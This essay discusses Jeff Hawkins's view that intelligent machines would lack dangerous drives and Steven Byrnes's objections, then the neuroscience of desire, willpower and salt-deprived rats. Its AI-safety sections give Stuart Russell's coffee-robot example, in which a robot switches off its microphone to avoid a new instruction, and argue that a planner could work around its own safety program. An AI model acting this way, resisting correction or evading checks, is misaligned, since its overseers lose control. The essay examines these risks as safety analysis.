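1. Fear, hunger, aggression and the desire to survive and reproduce come from the old brain.
2. The neocortex learns a model of the world, and the model has no goals of its own.
3. Intelligence is the ability to learn such a model. An intelligent machine therefore needs an equivalent of the neocortex, and its designers can choose which functions of the old brain to include.
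4. Designers have no reason to include human drives for survival or dominance. A machine that doesn't reproduce and evolve won't acquire those drives by itself.
5. Therefore an intelligent machine will have no dangerous goals unless people go out of their way to give it some.

Hawkins says an intelligent machine needs three things: a body or some other way to move sensors, an equivalent of the neocortex, and some functions of the old brain. Popular summaries often mention only the neocortex. The old-brain functions include basic movements, built-in safety behaviour and goals. A drone that delivers emergency supplies, for example, should be able to fly and avoid obstacles without its intelligent part having to work out how.

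He also answers people who compare advanced AI to the arrival of colonists with better weapons. He says superior technology helped the colonists, but their motives were greed and the desire for dominance, which come from the old brain. He adds that introduced germs, which have no intelligence, killed more indigenous people than the invaders did directly.

Hawkins rejects the idea of a machine that pursues one goal and ignores every later instruction. He argues that nobody would deliberately build a car that won't stop, and that even a badly designed machine could not take over the world's resources unless people let it. In the foreword, Dawkins describes Hawkins's view that an AI without an old brain would have no reason to wish us harm. Dawkins suspects this view may be controversial, and says he has great respect for people who fear superintelligent machines.

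### Harris's challenge

Sam Harris (2021) challenged Hawkins on these points in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of his podcast *Making Sense*. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them. He said that with that much complexity, there must be countless ways to stumble into disaster despite our best efforts.

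Hawkins replied that people who fear this outcome don't understand what intelligence is. He thinks they confuse having an intelligent machine with how humans have treated animals and each other. He expects something more like "a smart computer". He said people could put bad things into it, just as they could make bad cars, and added, "But we don't do that." He also told Harris that he worries about the risks a lot and doesn't want to do something stupid.

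The blogger objected that a society's norms about what "we" do can break down. This is a fair concern about people who build dangerous machines on purpose or through carelessness. Harris's argument is harder to answer because it also applies to careful people who make a mistake.

Hawkins writes in his book that a silicon neocortex might run a million times faster than ours, but a machine would still have to wait for telescopes, factories and laboratory rats before it could learn from them. This is a reason to doubt that a machine's knowledge would explode. But even a machine that learns slowly can make plans that its owners can't understand.

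In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins said he expects intelligent machines to sometimes ignore commands, as his car does when it brakes to avoid an obstacle. He thinks they will do so because engineers programmed them to, not because they have developed their own goals. The danger he fears is self-replication, since an engineered virus could wipe out humanity without any intelligence. Fridman suggested that companies might find it profitable to build machines that build more machines, and Hawkins proposed regulating them.

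### Where the machine's goals come from

Byrnes accepts most of the first three premises but objects that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A cortex without drives has no reason to prefer one action to another, so a useful agent needs some source of reward, and whether it is safe depends on that source. Hawkins comes close to making this point himself when he says he doesn't want to send robots to build a settlement on Mars, only to find them lying in the sun all day charging their batteries.

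Giving the robots a goal is harder than it sounds. Suppose the engineers write a simple program that rates plans for building the settlement. A robot may need a lubricant for a gear in a machine that makes oxygen, but the rating program has no concept of a lubricant. The robot must learn to value finding one, much as the simple agent learned to seek out a door that led to food, and so it acquires a goal that the engineers never listed. Hawkins allows for this, since he says that a machine's goals could be learned, like a person's idea of a good life, but it means that the designers no longer choose all of the machine's goals.

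A goal can also lead to dangerous behaviour that nobody built in. Byrnes uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot has the single goal of fetching coffee:

1. Its owner approaches to tell it to fetch tea instead.
2. The robot predicts that after hearing this it will want to fetch tea, and the coffee will never arrive.
3. It still judges plans by whether the coffee arrives, so this outcome gets a low score.
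4. A plan in which it switches off its microphone first gets a higher score.

The robot doesn't fear death or want power. It resists a new instruction only because it would prevent the robot from reaching its present goal. If this reasoning is right, premise 4 is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because a machine without a survival instinct can still have a reason to resist being changed or switched off.

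Hawkins's book contains an example of a learner defeating the purpose of its drives. He praises birth control because it lets people fully satisfy the old brain's drive for sex without having the children that the drive evolved to produce. He calls this a way for the neocortex to get the upper hand. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins recommends getting around our built-in motives yet sees little danger that a machine might do the same with the motives we give it.

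### What Hawkins could answer

Hawkins could say that the coffee robot is badly designed, and that its goal should be to fetch coffee unless its owner says otherwise, with a safety system underneath. Byrnes agrees that this would be a better goal, but says that no one knows how to install it reliably in a brain-like machine. A car's emergency brake only has to detect obstacles, because the car isn't looking for ways around the brake. An intelligent planner could look for ways around a simple safety program inside it, unless keeping the program working is also one of its goals. Hawkins and Byrnes therefore disagree about how difficult the engineering is, which Hawkins's theory of the neocortex doesn't settle.

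Hawkins could also rely on limits on what machines control. We already require several people to launch a nuclear missile, and he wants similar care with machines. This defence would work even if he were wrong about the brain, but it requires the people who deploy the machines to keep to the limits.

His most distinctive answer would be for engineers to build a system that, like a map, only models the world. People would ask it questions and decide what to do with the answers. Such a system would need no goals about the world, so it would have no goals to protect. One reader of Byrnes's series suggested a similar system, an artificial cortex directed by written prompts.

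Byrnes was drawn to this idea for a month or two, then lost his enthusiasm. He came to think that such a system offered weaker guarantees of safety than he first thought. He also expects that people will want machines that act, and that they won't all agree to do without them unless someone can prove that such machines would cause a catastrophe.

His third reason is that a system trained only to predict may have trouble with hard problems. It may answer when the answer comes immediately, but a hard problem requires choosing what to think about next, breaking the problem into parts and giving up on dead ends. Byrnes argues that people learn to do these things because some thoughts are more rewarding than others. If so, a system without reward would have trouble learning to think well, and a system with a reward for thinking would no longer be just a world model. He admits that he may be wrong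 and would not discourage others from trying.

Large language models are some evidence that he underestimated prediction, because they have learned a great deal from predicting text and people direct them with prompts. But they don't test prediction alone, since developers now also train them with reinforcement learning to solve problems and carry out long tasks.

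## A hunger striker: rival drives within one system of evaluation

A prisoner on hunger strike for his country's freedom has a piece of bread within reach. Many people would say his desire to eat comes from his innate drives, and his desire to keep fasting comes from reason or his better self. Hawkins's theory attributes the desire for bread to the old brain and the desire for freedom to the new brain.

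The prisoner is a harder case for Byrnes than the dieter. Illness is unpleasant, so an innate drive could easily make a dieter care about avoiding it, but there is no obvious innate drive for political freedom. Byrnes still holds that both of the prisoner's desires ultimately come from innate drives. He compares the prisoner to someone who is very hungry and very sleepy, and must neglect one need to satisfy the other. He rewrote this explanation in January 2026 and again in June.

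The explanation depends on his model of how the brain makes decisions. He presents this model as his current belief and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it.

### From a thought to a decision

In Byrnes's model, a decision has five steps:

1. A thought arises in the cortex. It may be a plan, a memory, a tune or anything else a person can have in mind.
2. The thought assessors take the thought as input, and each predicts one signal of the steering subsystem. When someone thinks "I'm going to eat sweets now", one assessor predicts a sweet taste, even if there are no sweets in sight.
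3. Together, the predictions make up what Byrnes calls a *scorecard*.
4. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scorecard with information of their own, such as how hungry the body is, and compute the valence. They also trigger bodily reactions such as goosebumps.
5. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, leads to related thoughts and can start to control movement. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and another takes its place.

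Byrnes needs the scorecard because, as he argued about the mouse, genes can't wire an innate circuit to learned content such as the idea of a comrade or a prison. They can wire it to the assessors, which predict the same set of signals in every brain, although the predicted values differ from person to person. For example, everyone has an assessor that predicts goosebumps. Nobody has a built-in assessor for debt, but the thought of debt can still make people shudder once their assessors have learned what debt leads to.

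The assessors learn when the innate circuits correct them. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes illustrates this with a story from David Burns, a psychiatrist who was afraid of heights as a boy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about fifteen minutes of terror, it suddenly disappeared for good. Byrnes suggests that a fear predictor kept giving the same output because nothing around the boy was changing, until an innate circuit overrode it and calmed his body. He thinks the mismatch then retrained the predictor. Byrnes believes this explanation but admits that it feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation".

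One assessor predicts valence itself, which matters for any plan whose benefits take time to arrive. Byrnes's example is a person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. During the 30 seconds on the stairs, nothing pleasant has happened yet, so the innate circuits have little information. They use the learned prediction that the plan is good, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, they respond to its warmth instead. They can also override a prediction before the outcome arrives. A prisoner who fasts for weeks would depend on learned predictions for much longer than someone fetching a sweater.

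In the model, people also compare plans largely one after another. Byrnes thinks that a thought like "I'll go to the gym" involves cells across much of the cortex, and that "I'll go to the café" needs many of the same cells in a different pattern, so the brain has to try them one at a time. Rats seem to do something similar. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus represented first one path ahead and then the other.

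### The bread in numbers

To illustrate the model, suppose that only two assessors matter, one for food and one for admiration from people the prisoner respects. Suppose also that the innate circuits multiply the food prediction by 6 and the admiration prediction by 5, then add the results. A negative admiration prediction means he expects contempt. Byrnes gives no such formula, and nobody knows how the real circuits combine their inputs.

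| Thought | Food predicted | Admiration predicted | Score when food has a weight of 6 | Score when food has a weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat the bread" | 0.9 | 0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| "Keep fasting" | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Eating betrays my comrades" | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

With a food weight of 6, "eat the bread" scores 5.4 and "keep fasting" scores 3.0. If the prisoner thought no further, he would eat. But it occurs to him that eating betrays his comrades. The food prediction still adds 5.4, but the expected contempt subtracts 0.8 × 5 = 4.0, which leaves 1.4. Eating now scores lower than fasting, so he keeps fasting.

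As he gets hungrier, the innate circuits give food more weight. At a weight of 9, even the thought of betraying his comrades scores 8.1 − 4.0 = 4.1, and he breaks his fast. The tipping point is a weight of about 7.8. He may have learned nothing new about freedom, bread or his comrades.

"Eat the bread" and "eating betrays my comrades" describe the same action, but they score differently because the innate circuits evaluate a plan as the person currently thinks of it. In Byrnes's model, the learned part of the brain can affect the outcome by describing the choice differently, though it can't simply decide that freedom matters more. If the prisoner pictured the whole country hearing of his courage, and this raised the admiration prediction for fasting to 0.9, fasting would score 4.5 and he would keep fasting even at a food weight of 9.

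This has limits because, as Byrnes points out, linking an unpleasant plan to an attractive idea also makes the idea less attractive. Someone who gets himself to the gym by thinking about health may come to find the thought of health exhausting. For the same reason, a person can't get through 500 unpleasant tasks by telling himself each time that he keeps his commitments.

### Two gears in one machine

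Byrnes compares the two subsystems to connected gears in a single machine and concludes that they are not two agents. The learning subsystem can't sustain a thought unless the steering subsystem's innate circuits give it a positive valence. The steering subsystem doesn't understand the world and has no explicit goals for the future.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who thinks, "I am going to surgically alter my own steering subsystem." The assessors convert this thought into a scorecard, which the innate circuits process, and the resulting valence may well be strongly positive. The innate circuits themselves produced the valence that made the plan attractive, so Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to say that the learning subsystem has outwitted the steering subsystem.

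Byrnes's model is a direct alternative to Hawkins's two roommates. It also avoids the difficulty in Hawkins's account, in which the neocortex has no goals but still wants to avoid cake. In Byrnes's model, the dieter's predicted illness matters because it changes the scorecard.

It is less clear how much the innate circuits contribute to a decision about the distant future. A reader asked Byrnes whether all the information that selects between thoughts comes from the learning subsystem whenever these circuits adopt the learned guess about valence. He answered that this is basically right within the simplifications of his model. During a long fast, the attraction of freedom may therefore depend almost entirely on learned guesses, while hunger acts on the innate circuits directly. Someone could reasonably call this a conflict between a learned value and an innate signal. Byrnes can answer that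 earlier innate signals trained the learned value. This supports his claim about where the two desires come from, but the two-party description may still fit the moment when the prisoner looks at the bread.

### Why the cause gets the better plans

If the prisoner's desire to eat and his desire to fast both come from innate drives, it is odd that he plans so much further ahead for the fast. He may give his bread away before he gets too hungry, or announce his fast in public so that stopping would be humiliating. He seems unlikely to plan so carefully to make sure that he eats.

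Byrnes offers an explanation in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), the last part of a series on how people understand their own minds. It depends on *self-reflective* thoughts, in which people think about themselves doing or wanting something. "Warm bread" is not self-reflective, whereas "me, eating the bread" is. The explanation goes like this:

1. Any thought with positive valence starts a search for ways to make it come true. This applies to bread as much as to freedom.
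2. The most sophisticated plans have to take account of the planner's own future moods and weaknesses, so they bring up self-reflective thoughts.
3. People strongly associate thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others, which brings in social drives such as pride.
4. If the self-reflective thought is unpleasant, the search loses its appeal and stops. If it is pleasant, the search can go on for a long time.

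In one of his examples, a smoker who is trying to quit could plan to visit a friend whose house smells of smoke, so that the smell would overcome his resolution. To make that plan he has to think about himself breaking the resolution, which feels bad, so he abandons the idea. A quicker plan may succeed because he never gets as far as thinking about himself. In *The Active Self*, an earlier part of the same series, the smoker takes everything out of a bag, gets the cigarette at the bottom and puts everything back. This takes several steps and some knowledge of the world, but people tend to say afterwards that they did it "unthinkingly".

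The evidence for this explanation is mostly introspection, and some cases are hard to fit to it. People with a secret drinking problem may hide bottles and prepare excuses for years, although they are ashamed of drinking. Byrnes allows for exceptions, but he expects them to be fairly fast and simple. He could say that these drinkers find the thought of themselves drinking acceptable while they are planning. But unless someone can measure valence separately from behaviour, he could say the same about any plan people carry out.

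The same problem came up in an online exchange between Byrnes and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, about an earlier version of the theory. In that version, plans such as going to the gym become more appealing the more we think about them. Alexander objected that he finds the thought of staying in a warm bed pleasant, while his thoughts about the gym are mostly guilty. Byrnes replied that if Alexander goes to the gym anyway, something about going must appeal to him more. If the only evidence that a thought was more appealing is that the person acted on it, the theory can't predict anyone's choices or be wrong about them.

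### What willpower is

Willpower puzzles philosophers because, if people always do what they most want, it is unclear how they could resist what they most want. In Byrnes's model, people can resist a temptation by keeping it out of mind. Someone who wants to get out of bed can concentrate on the thought of getting up so firmly that he never notices how comfortable the pillow is. Byrnes thinks this is what we call applying willpower. As with other forms of self-management, people can mostly do this only for goals they feel good about having.

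To explain why willpower sometimes fails, Byrnes proposes another innate drive, which makes deliberate control of attention unpleasant in itself. With the invented numbers above, suppose food has a weight of 9 and the prisoner concentrates on "keep fasting", which scores 3.0. If the effort subtracts 2 points, the score stays positive and he can keep the thought in mind. If he is exhausted and the effort subtracts 3.5 points, the score falls below zero and he lets the thought go. He can reduce this penalty by concentrating less, but then his attention may turn to the bread.

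Byrnes believes the drive evolved because wandering thoughts are sometimes useful and concentration blocks them. He rejects the popular idea that concentrating uses up energy. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and concentrating can add only a small fraction of that. Alexander agrees, noting in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021) that other researchers failed to replicate the main experiments behind the theory that willpower depends on glucose.

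Nobody has yet shown that the drive exists. Byrnes says researchers could in principle look for a signal in the brainstem that tracks how hard a person is controlling attention and lowers valence to match, but he doesn't think anyone has tried.

Alexander's essay also objects to a theory from the psychologist Robert Kurzban, and the objection applies to this proposal too. Kurzban thinks the feeling of effort reflects opportunity cost, the value of whatever else we could be doing. Alexander says he can play the computer game *Civilization* for ten hours without feeling any effort, yet five seconds of putting away dishes feels like an enormous effort. Byrnes could answer that the game holds the player's attention by itself, so the player hardly has to control his attention. Dishes don't hold attention, and the thought of them has to compete with everything more interesting. Effort would then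 depend on how much control a task requires, not on what the person gives up by doing it.

### Why hunger feels like an intruder

Psychologists call a desire *ego-syntonic* if it fits the person's idea of himself, and *ego-dystonic* if it feels like an intrusion. The prisoner regards the desire for freedom as his own, while hunger seems to happen to him. Byrnes takes reports of this difference seriously but doesn't accept them as descriptions of brain anatomy.

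Byrnes thinks that people learn a concept of themselves the way they learn any other concept. They notice that thoughts about a goal often lead to planning, and that the planning produces surprising ideas but tends to reach the goal. They can explain this most simply by supposing that something inside them does the planning because it wants the goal. Byrnes calls this imagined planner the Active Self, and he says that nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

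A desire then feels like one's own if it comes with sustained planning. Someone who tries not to scratch an itch but scratches it anyway concludes that he didn't want to scratch and that an urge made him do it. The prisoner similarly plans how to keep fasting, so he sees hunger as an obstacle. Sustained planning requires pleasant self-reflective thoughts, so people mostly identify with desires that reflect well on them.

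Byrnes used to explain this more cynically, by saying that people like to think of bad things as outside themselves. He now thinks they are drawing a conclusion from the evidence they have about their own motives. He admits that the two explanations mostly make the same predictions. The newer one may better explain why a tired person who says "Screw being my best self, I'm going to sleep" treats the decision as his own, even though it doesn't flatter him.

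Like Byrnes, *Whodunnit?*, a paper on free will, argues that people misread how their own decisions come about. In its account, intentions and actions arise together in neural systems that can predict what they are about to do. When such a prediction becomes conscious, a "self system" interprets the prediction as its own command. Both accounts treat the sense of being in charge as an interpretation, though they differ in the details.

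If this is right, Hawkins and many others have wrongly matched a real difference between two kinds of desire to a real division in the brain. The hunger striker's sense that his hunger comes from outside him would not be evidence that it comes from a separate part of his brain.

### Does every desire start with an innate drive?

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes recalls a funder of AI safety research confidently telling him that desires for friendship and justice come purely from reason. Byrnes first asks in reply why the prisoner cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If freedom matters because it leads to something else, we can ask why that matters, and so on. Eventually something has to feel good or bad in itself, and Byrnes says this feeling must come from an innate drive.

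The chain of questions has to end somewhere, but it could also end in a goal built into the cortex or in the prisoner's judgement that freedom is worth having. Byrnes offers three further arguments.

The first involves MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Byrnes says that if its reward function always returns 0, it will produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice". This is because the learning rule shrinks any accidental values towards 0. For example, if a final position starts with a value of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value changes to 0.4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0.4) = 0.2, then to 0.1, and so on. Planning can't help, since no outcome is worth more than any other.

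This is a thought experiment, but it is convincing for programs like MuZero. It applies to people only if human brains also get all their preferences from reward, and someone who thinks the cortex has built-in goals would deny that.

Large language models complicate the argument too. A model that has only learned to predict text can write a moving plea for justice, although no reward function favoured justice. Byrnes says that language models learn mainly by a kind of imitation that turns observations directly into behaviour, and that nothing in biology learns this way. If he is right, the argument still works for brains, but it depends on a claim about how brains learn rather than on what is true of all learning machines.

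Byrnes's second argument comes from research on rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. So the hypothalamus is not just a source of selfish urges, and he fully expects the same to be true of humans.

This is the only one of the three arguments based on experiments, and it makes it more plausible that care for others has innate roots. But Byrnes explains why it is hard to go further. Brain scans can't pick out the tiny clusters of cells in the human hypothalamus. He thinks human social instincts differ from those of mice in important ways, and even in rodents, researchers know what only a small fraction of the clusters do. A mouse looking after its pups is also very different from a prisoner starving for a political cause. To connect the two, Byrnes relies on social drives,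 such as a drive to feel liked or admired, but he is still trying to establish how these drives work. And even if some caring behaviour starts in the hypothalamus, it doesn't follow that every desire does.

The third argument draws on the philosopher David Hume's principle that statements about how things are don't by themselves imply anything about how they ought to be. Byrnes applies this to the brain. He says that without the steering subsystem, the cortex could only learn to predict what it senses, so it would learn a great deal about how things are but nothing about how they ought to be. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's principle.

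Someone can accept Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still reject Byrnes's argument. The principle is about which statements follow from which, and a desire isn't a statement that someone has to derive from others. A philosopher who accepts the principle could also hold that reason lets us recognise some "oughts" directly. Byrnes needs a different claim of Hume's, that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

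The arguments from MuZero and from Hume also share the assumption that the human cortex starts with no goals and only learns to predict, so they can't serve as separate evidence that it does.

### Can reason move us by itself?

Immanuel Kant held that reason can itself motivate action, and some modern philosophers agree. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that people who act on reasons also have a desire to act, but argues that recognising the reason can produce the desire. A person who knows he will be hungry tomorrow has a reason to buy food today, even if he has no appetite now. On Nagel's view, recognising that reason can be enough to make him want to go to the shop. The hunger-striking prisoner could likewise judge that his people have a right to freedom, and want to keep fasting because of that judgement.

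Byrnes would ask why this judgement motivates the prisoner when so many other true beliefs do not. Nagel could say that the judgement is a good reason, and that rational people respond to good reasons much as they respond to good evidence.

Byrnes's model suggests another reply, that the prisoner could not have thought the matter through unless the innate circuits had rewarded the thinking. That may be true, but a calculator also needs electricity to add, and the electricity doesn't determine the answer. Innate drives might likewise be necessary for reasoning without being the source of the motivation that results from it.

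The dispute between Hume's followers and Kant's is therefore still open, and Byrnes takes a side in it with his model. A defender of Nagel could accept most of the model, including the scorecard, and add that some judgements produce a positive valence because they are judgements about reasons. To do more than rename parts of the model, the defender would have to explain how a brain that learns from scratch comes to give judgements about reasons this effect.

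### Alexander's competing bids

Alexander's theory keeps a separate role for conscious reasoning without relying on Kant. It draws on the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's account of how lampreys, a simple kind of fish, choose what to do. Several regions of the lamprey's brain each bid for a particular action, such as fleeing or hunting. The striatum blocks every bid by default and lets through only the strongest.

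*Guyenet On Motivation* (Alexander, 2018) discusses a human parallel, abulia, which can follow brain damage. People with abulia may barely move, speak or report any thoughts. Researchers believe that their basal ganglia no longer respond to bids, and drugs that increase dopamine signalling help some of them recover. All bids fail in abulia, including those for food, so we can't tell from the condition where any particular bid gets its strength. That means we also can't tell from it whether reason needs help from an older system to move people, as followers of Hume might argue.

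In Alexander's theory of willpower, three processes make competing bids for action, and each bid is treated as evidence about what would be best to do. The first process is a bias towards staying still, which wins if there is no reason to do anything. The second favours whatever has brought the most reward in the past. The third is conscious calculation about the right thing to do. The basal ganglia weigh the evidence and select an action. A student plays games when homework is due because the evidence from past reward outweighs the evidence from reasoning. If his teacher threatens to fail him, the evidence from reasoning gets stronger and he may start work.

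Alexander supports this with the effects of drugs. He says stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, which makes conscious reasoning more convincing and helps people study. Antipsychotics lower dopamine, and at the very high doses doctors no longer use, patients might sit motionless and not even get up to eat. In his exchange with Byrnes, he argued that if stimulants strengthen noble motives and alcohol weakens them, noble and base motives probably come from different places in the brain.

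Byrnes agrees with Alexander that bidding is part of how the cortex arrives at a thought, but they disagree about what gives the noble bid its strength. In Alexander's theory, reasoning about the right thing to do counts as evidence in its own right, whereas in Byrnes's it counts only as far as it changes the valence. Byrnes explains the drugs' effect by saying that they make mental effort easier. Homework, exercise and willpower all take effort, so anything that makes effort easier will seem to favour noble motives.

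A choice in which the tempting option needs more concentration than the dutiful one would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a person ought to wash the dishes but would rather work on a difficult chess problem. Stimulants should make him more likely to choose the chess problem if they mainly make concentrating easier, and more likely to wash the dishes if they mainly strengthen his judgement about what he ought to do. Alexander's examples, such as studying, don't distinguish the two explanations because the dutiful option is also the one that needs more concentration.

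Alexander also objected that willpower doesn't feel like a search for a better description of a plan. When he resists an itch during meditation, the effort continues long after he has run out of new ways to think about it. Byrnes replied that the brainstem forces attention towards an itch, so the effort lies in keeping another thought in mind. Byrnes's 2024 account, which makes control of attention central to willpower, fits the itch better than an account based on reframing alone. It also fits the magnetic-pulse experiment by Figner and colleagues, which changed people's choices but not their ratings of the rewards. Weakening people's control of attention without changing valence should produce this result, but so could weakening other kinds of control.

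In another essay, *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander comes closer to Hawkins. He suggests that "I" might be the brain's planning module, which makes long-term plans and fights simpler instincts, though he says he doesn't know how true this is. He adds that an AI might also develop weakness of will. Training might first give it simple reflexes for a task and only later a planner, which would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things. The finished system might still fall back on its reflexes in some situations, even when its planner favoured something else.

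Such a machine's reflexes and planner would compete with each other. But the same training would have produced both, so the conflict would lie entirely within what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. People may also have conflicts of this kind, between a habit and a plan that both came from the same drive.

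## Rats, pigeons and raccoons: innate circuits that overrule learning

Byrnes's account of the hunger striker relies heavily on introspection. Animal experiments can more directly test one part of it, the claim that innate circuits can overrule what an animal has learned. A circuit could do this by changing how good or bad something seems, or by producing an action regardless of what the animal has learned about its consequences. Rats that crave salt are the best-known example of a change in value. Pigeons and raccoons show the effect on action when they behave in ways that make them less likely to get food, and people show a mild form of it when they press buttons for money.

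### A lever that predicts salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment with 12 rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. The rat couldn't prevent the squirt, and pressing the lever did nothing. A lever on the opposite wall predicted a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

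After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together imitate the signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one.

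Later that day the squirts of salt water resumed. The rats now stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good, about 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Five days after the test, when their salt balance was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever. If they had been guided only by their most recent experience of the strong salt water, which was pleasant, they should have kept approaching it.

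### Why a stored value fails

The simplest learning agent stores one number, called a *cached* value, for each cue, as in the earlier example of the bell and the light. If a squirt of disgusting salt water counts as −1, the lever's cached value is close to −1 after 50 pairings. The injections don't change that value, because the agent updates it only from what happens after the lever appears. On the first test trial it is still close to −1, so the agent should stay away from the lever.

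Even with new experience, this agent would update the lever's value only gradually. Suppose salt is now worth +1 and the learning rate is 0.5. After one pleasant squirt, the lever's value would be −1 + 0.5 × (1 − (−1)) = 0, leaving the agent indifferent to it. A second squirt would raise the value to 0.5, and only then would the agent be attracted to the lever, whereas the rats were attracted to it before their first pleasant squirt.

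A general increase in motivation can't explain the result either. It would multiply the learned value of −1 by a positive number, which leaves it negative, and it should also have made the sugar lever more attractive. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had already proposed a formula in which the body's state changes a learned value at the moment the cue appears. In one version, the state adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa) to the immediate reward. Normally κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value stays the same. If salt deficiency raises κ to about 7.4, the logarithm is 2, and −1 becomes +1.

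The formula can reproduce the rats' behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the brain selects which values κ should change. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that κ has to change the value of salt and leave the value of sugar alone. To do this, the brain must predict which taste is coming, and a cached value doesn't include that information. For example, a lever that predicts a salty squirt and a lever that predicts a mild electric shock could both have a cached value of −1.

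Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats learned to associate the lever with saltiness itself, separately from how unpleasant the saltiness was. When the lever appears, the brain predicts saltiness and evaluates it according to what the body needs now:

value of the cue now = probability of salt × value of salt in the body's present state

If the lever always predicts salt, and salt is worth −1 to a rat that has enough of it and +1 to a rat that doesn't, the lever's value switches from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat runs short of salt.

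It is still unclear where the +1 comes from. An agent that plans with a world model can look up how good an outcome was in the past, but these rats had only bad memories of strong salt. Dayan and Berridge admit that nobody has yet proposed a complete algorithm for producing the +1. They suggest that evolution may have built the necessary machinery into circuits below the cortex, because in an earlier experiment, rats whose neocortex had been removed still changed their response to what they had learned about salt when they became short of it.

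### Deferring and overriding

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an innate rule, something like "if the body lacks salt and a salty taste is about to arrive, make the valence positive". Like the mouse's escape from a hawk, this reaction would be dangerous to learn by trial and error, because salt deficiency can kill.

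One thought assessor predicts the taste, and another makes a learned guess about valence. The innate circuits can *defer* to this guess, as they do while someone climbs the stairs for a sweater, or *override* it with a value of their own. The table shows this for the salt lever, again with invented numbers.

| | Rat with enough salt | Rat short of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted taste | Salt | Salt |
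| Learned guess about valence | −1 | −1 |
| What the innate circuits do | Defer | Override |
| Actual valence | −1 | +1 |

Both learned predictions are the same in the two columns. Only the innate response to them changes, so the rat needs no new experience.

Byrnes criticises Dayan and Berridge for calling the rats' behaviour "model-based". He thinks this confuses an innate rule with planning that uses a world model learned by the cortex. He concedes that the dispute is partly about words. The two explanations are also closer than he suggests, since both require a learned prediction of saltiness and allow for innate circuits below the cortex that turn the prediction into a value.

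The rats without a neocortex are evidence for an innate rule of this kind, but they are a slight problem for Byrnes's model, in which the assessors mainly get their input from thoughts that arise in the cortex. He could answer that an assessor can learn from any signal that reaches it, including signals from elsewhere in the brain. A lever and a sound are also much simpler to represent than a plan.

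Byrnes isn't certain that an override happened. Laboratory rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. If so, their valence assessor could have learned that salty things are good when the body is short of salt, and generalised this to the lever. The innate circuits would then have deferred to a learned guess. He doesn't favour this explanation, but he thinks researchers should check it.

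Dopamine recordings suggest that the body's needs can quickly change a learned value in other cases too. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, let rats eat until they were full. A food cue then triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, although the rats had not experienced the cue and the food together since becoming full. The model in *Reward Bases* would produce this effect because it learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each value by how much the animal currently needs that reward. A cue for an unneeded food therefore loses value on the next trial.

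Dopamine's role in causing the change is less clear. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the combination of the lever and the salt deficiency strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain area that supplies it with dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports no effect on salt appetite when dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens were blocked. That result may not extend to learned cues such as the lever.

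### Thirsty rats that don't work for a drink

Innate circuits don't always correct a learned value in time. Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, pressed the lever much more. Apparently the rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

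Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats short of salt didn't work for it until they had tasted it in that state, so the difference isn't simply between salt and water.

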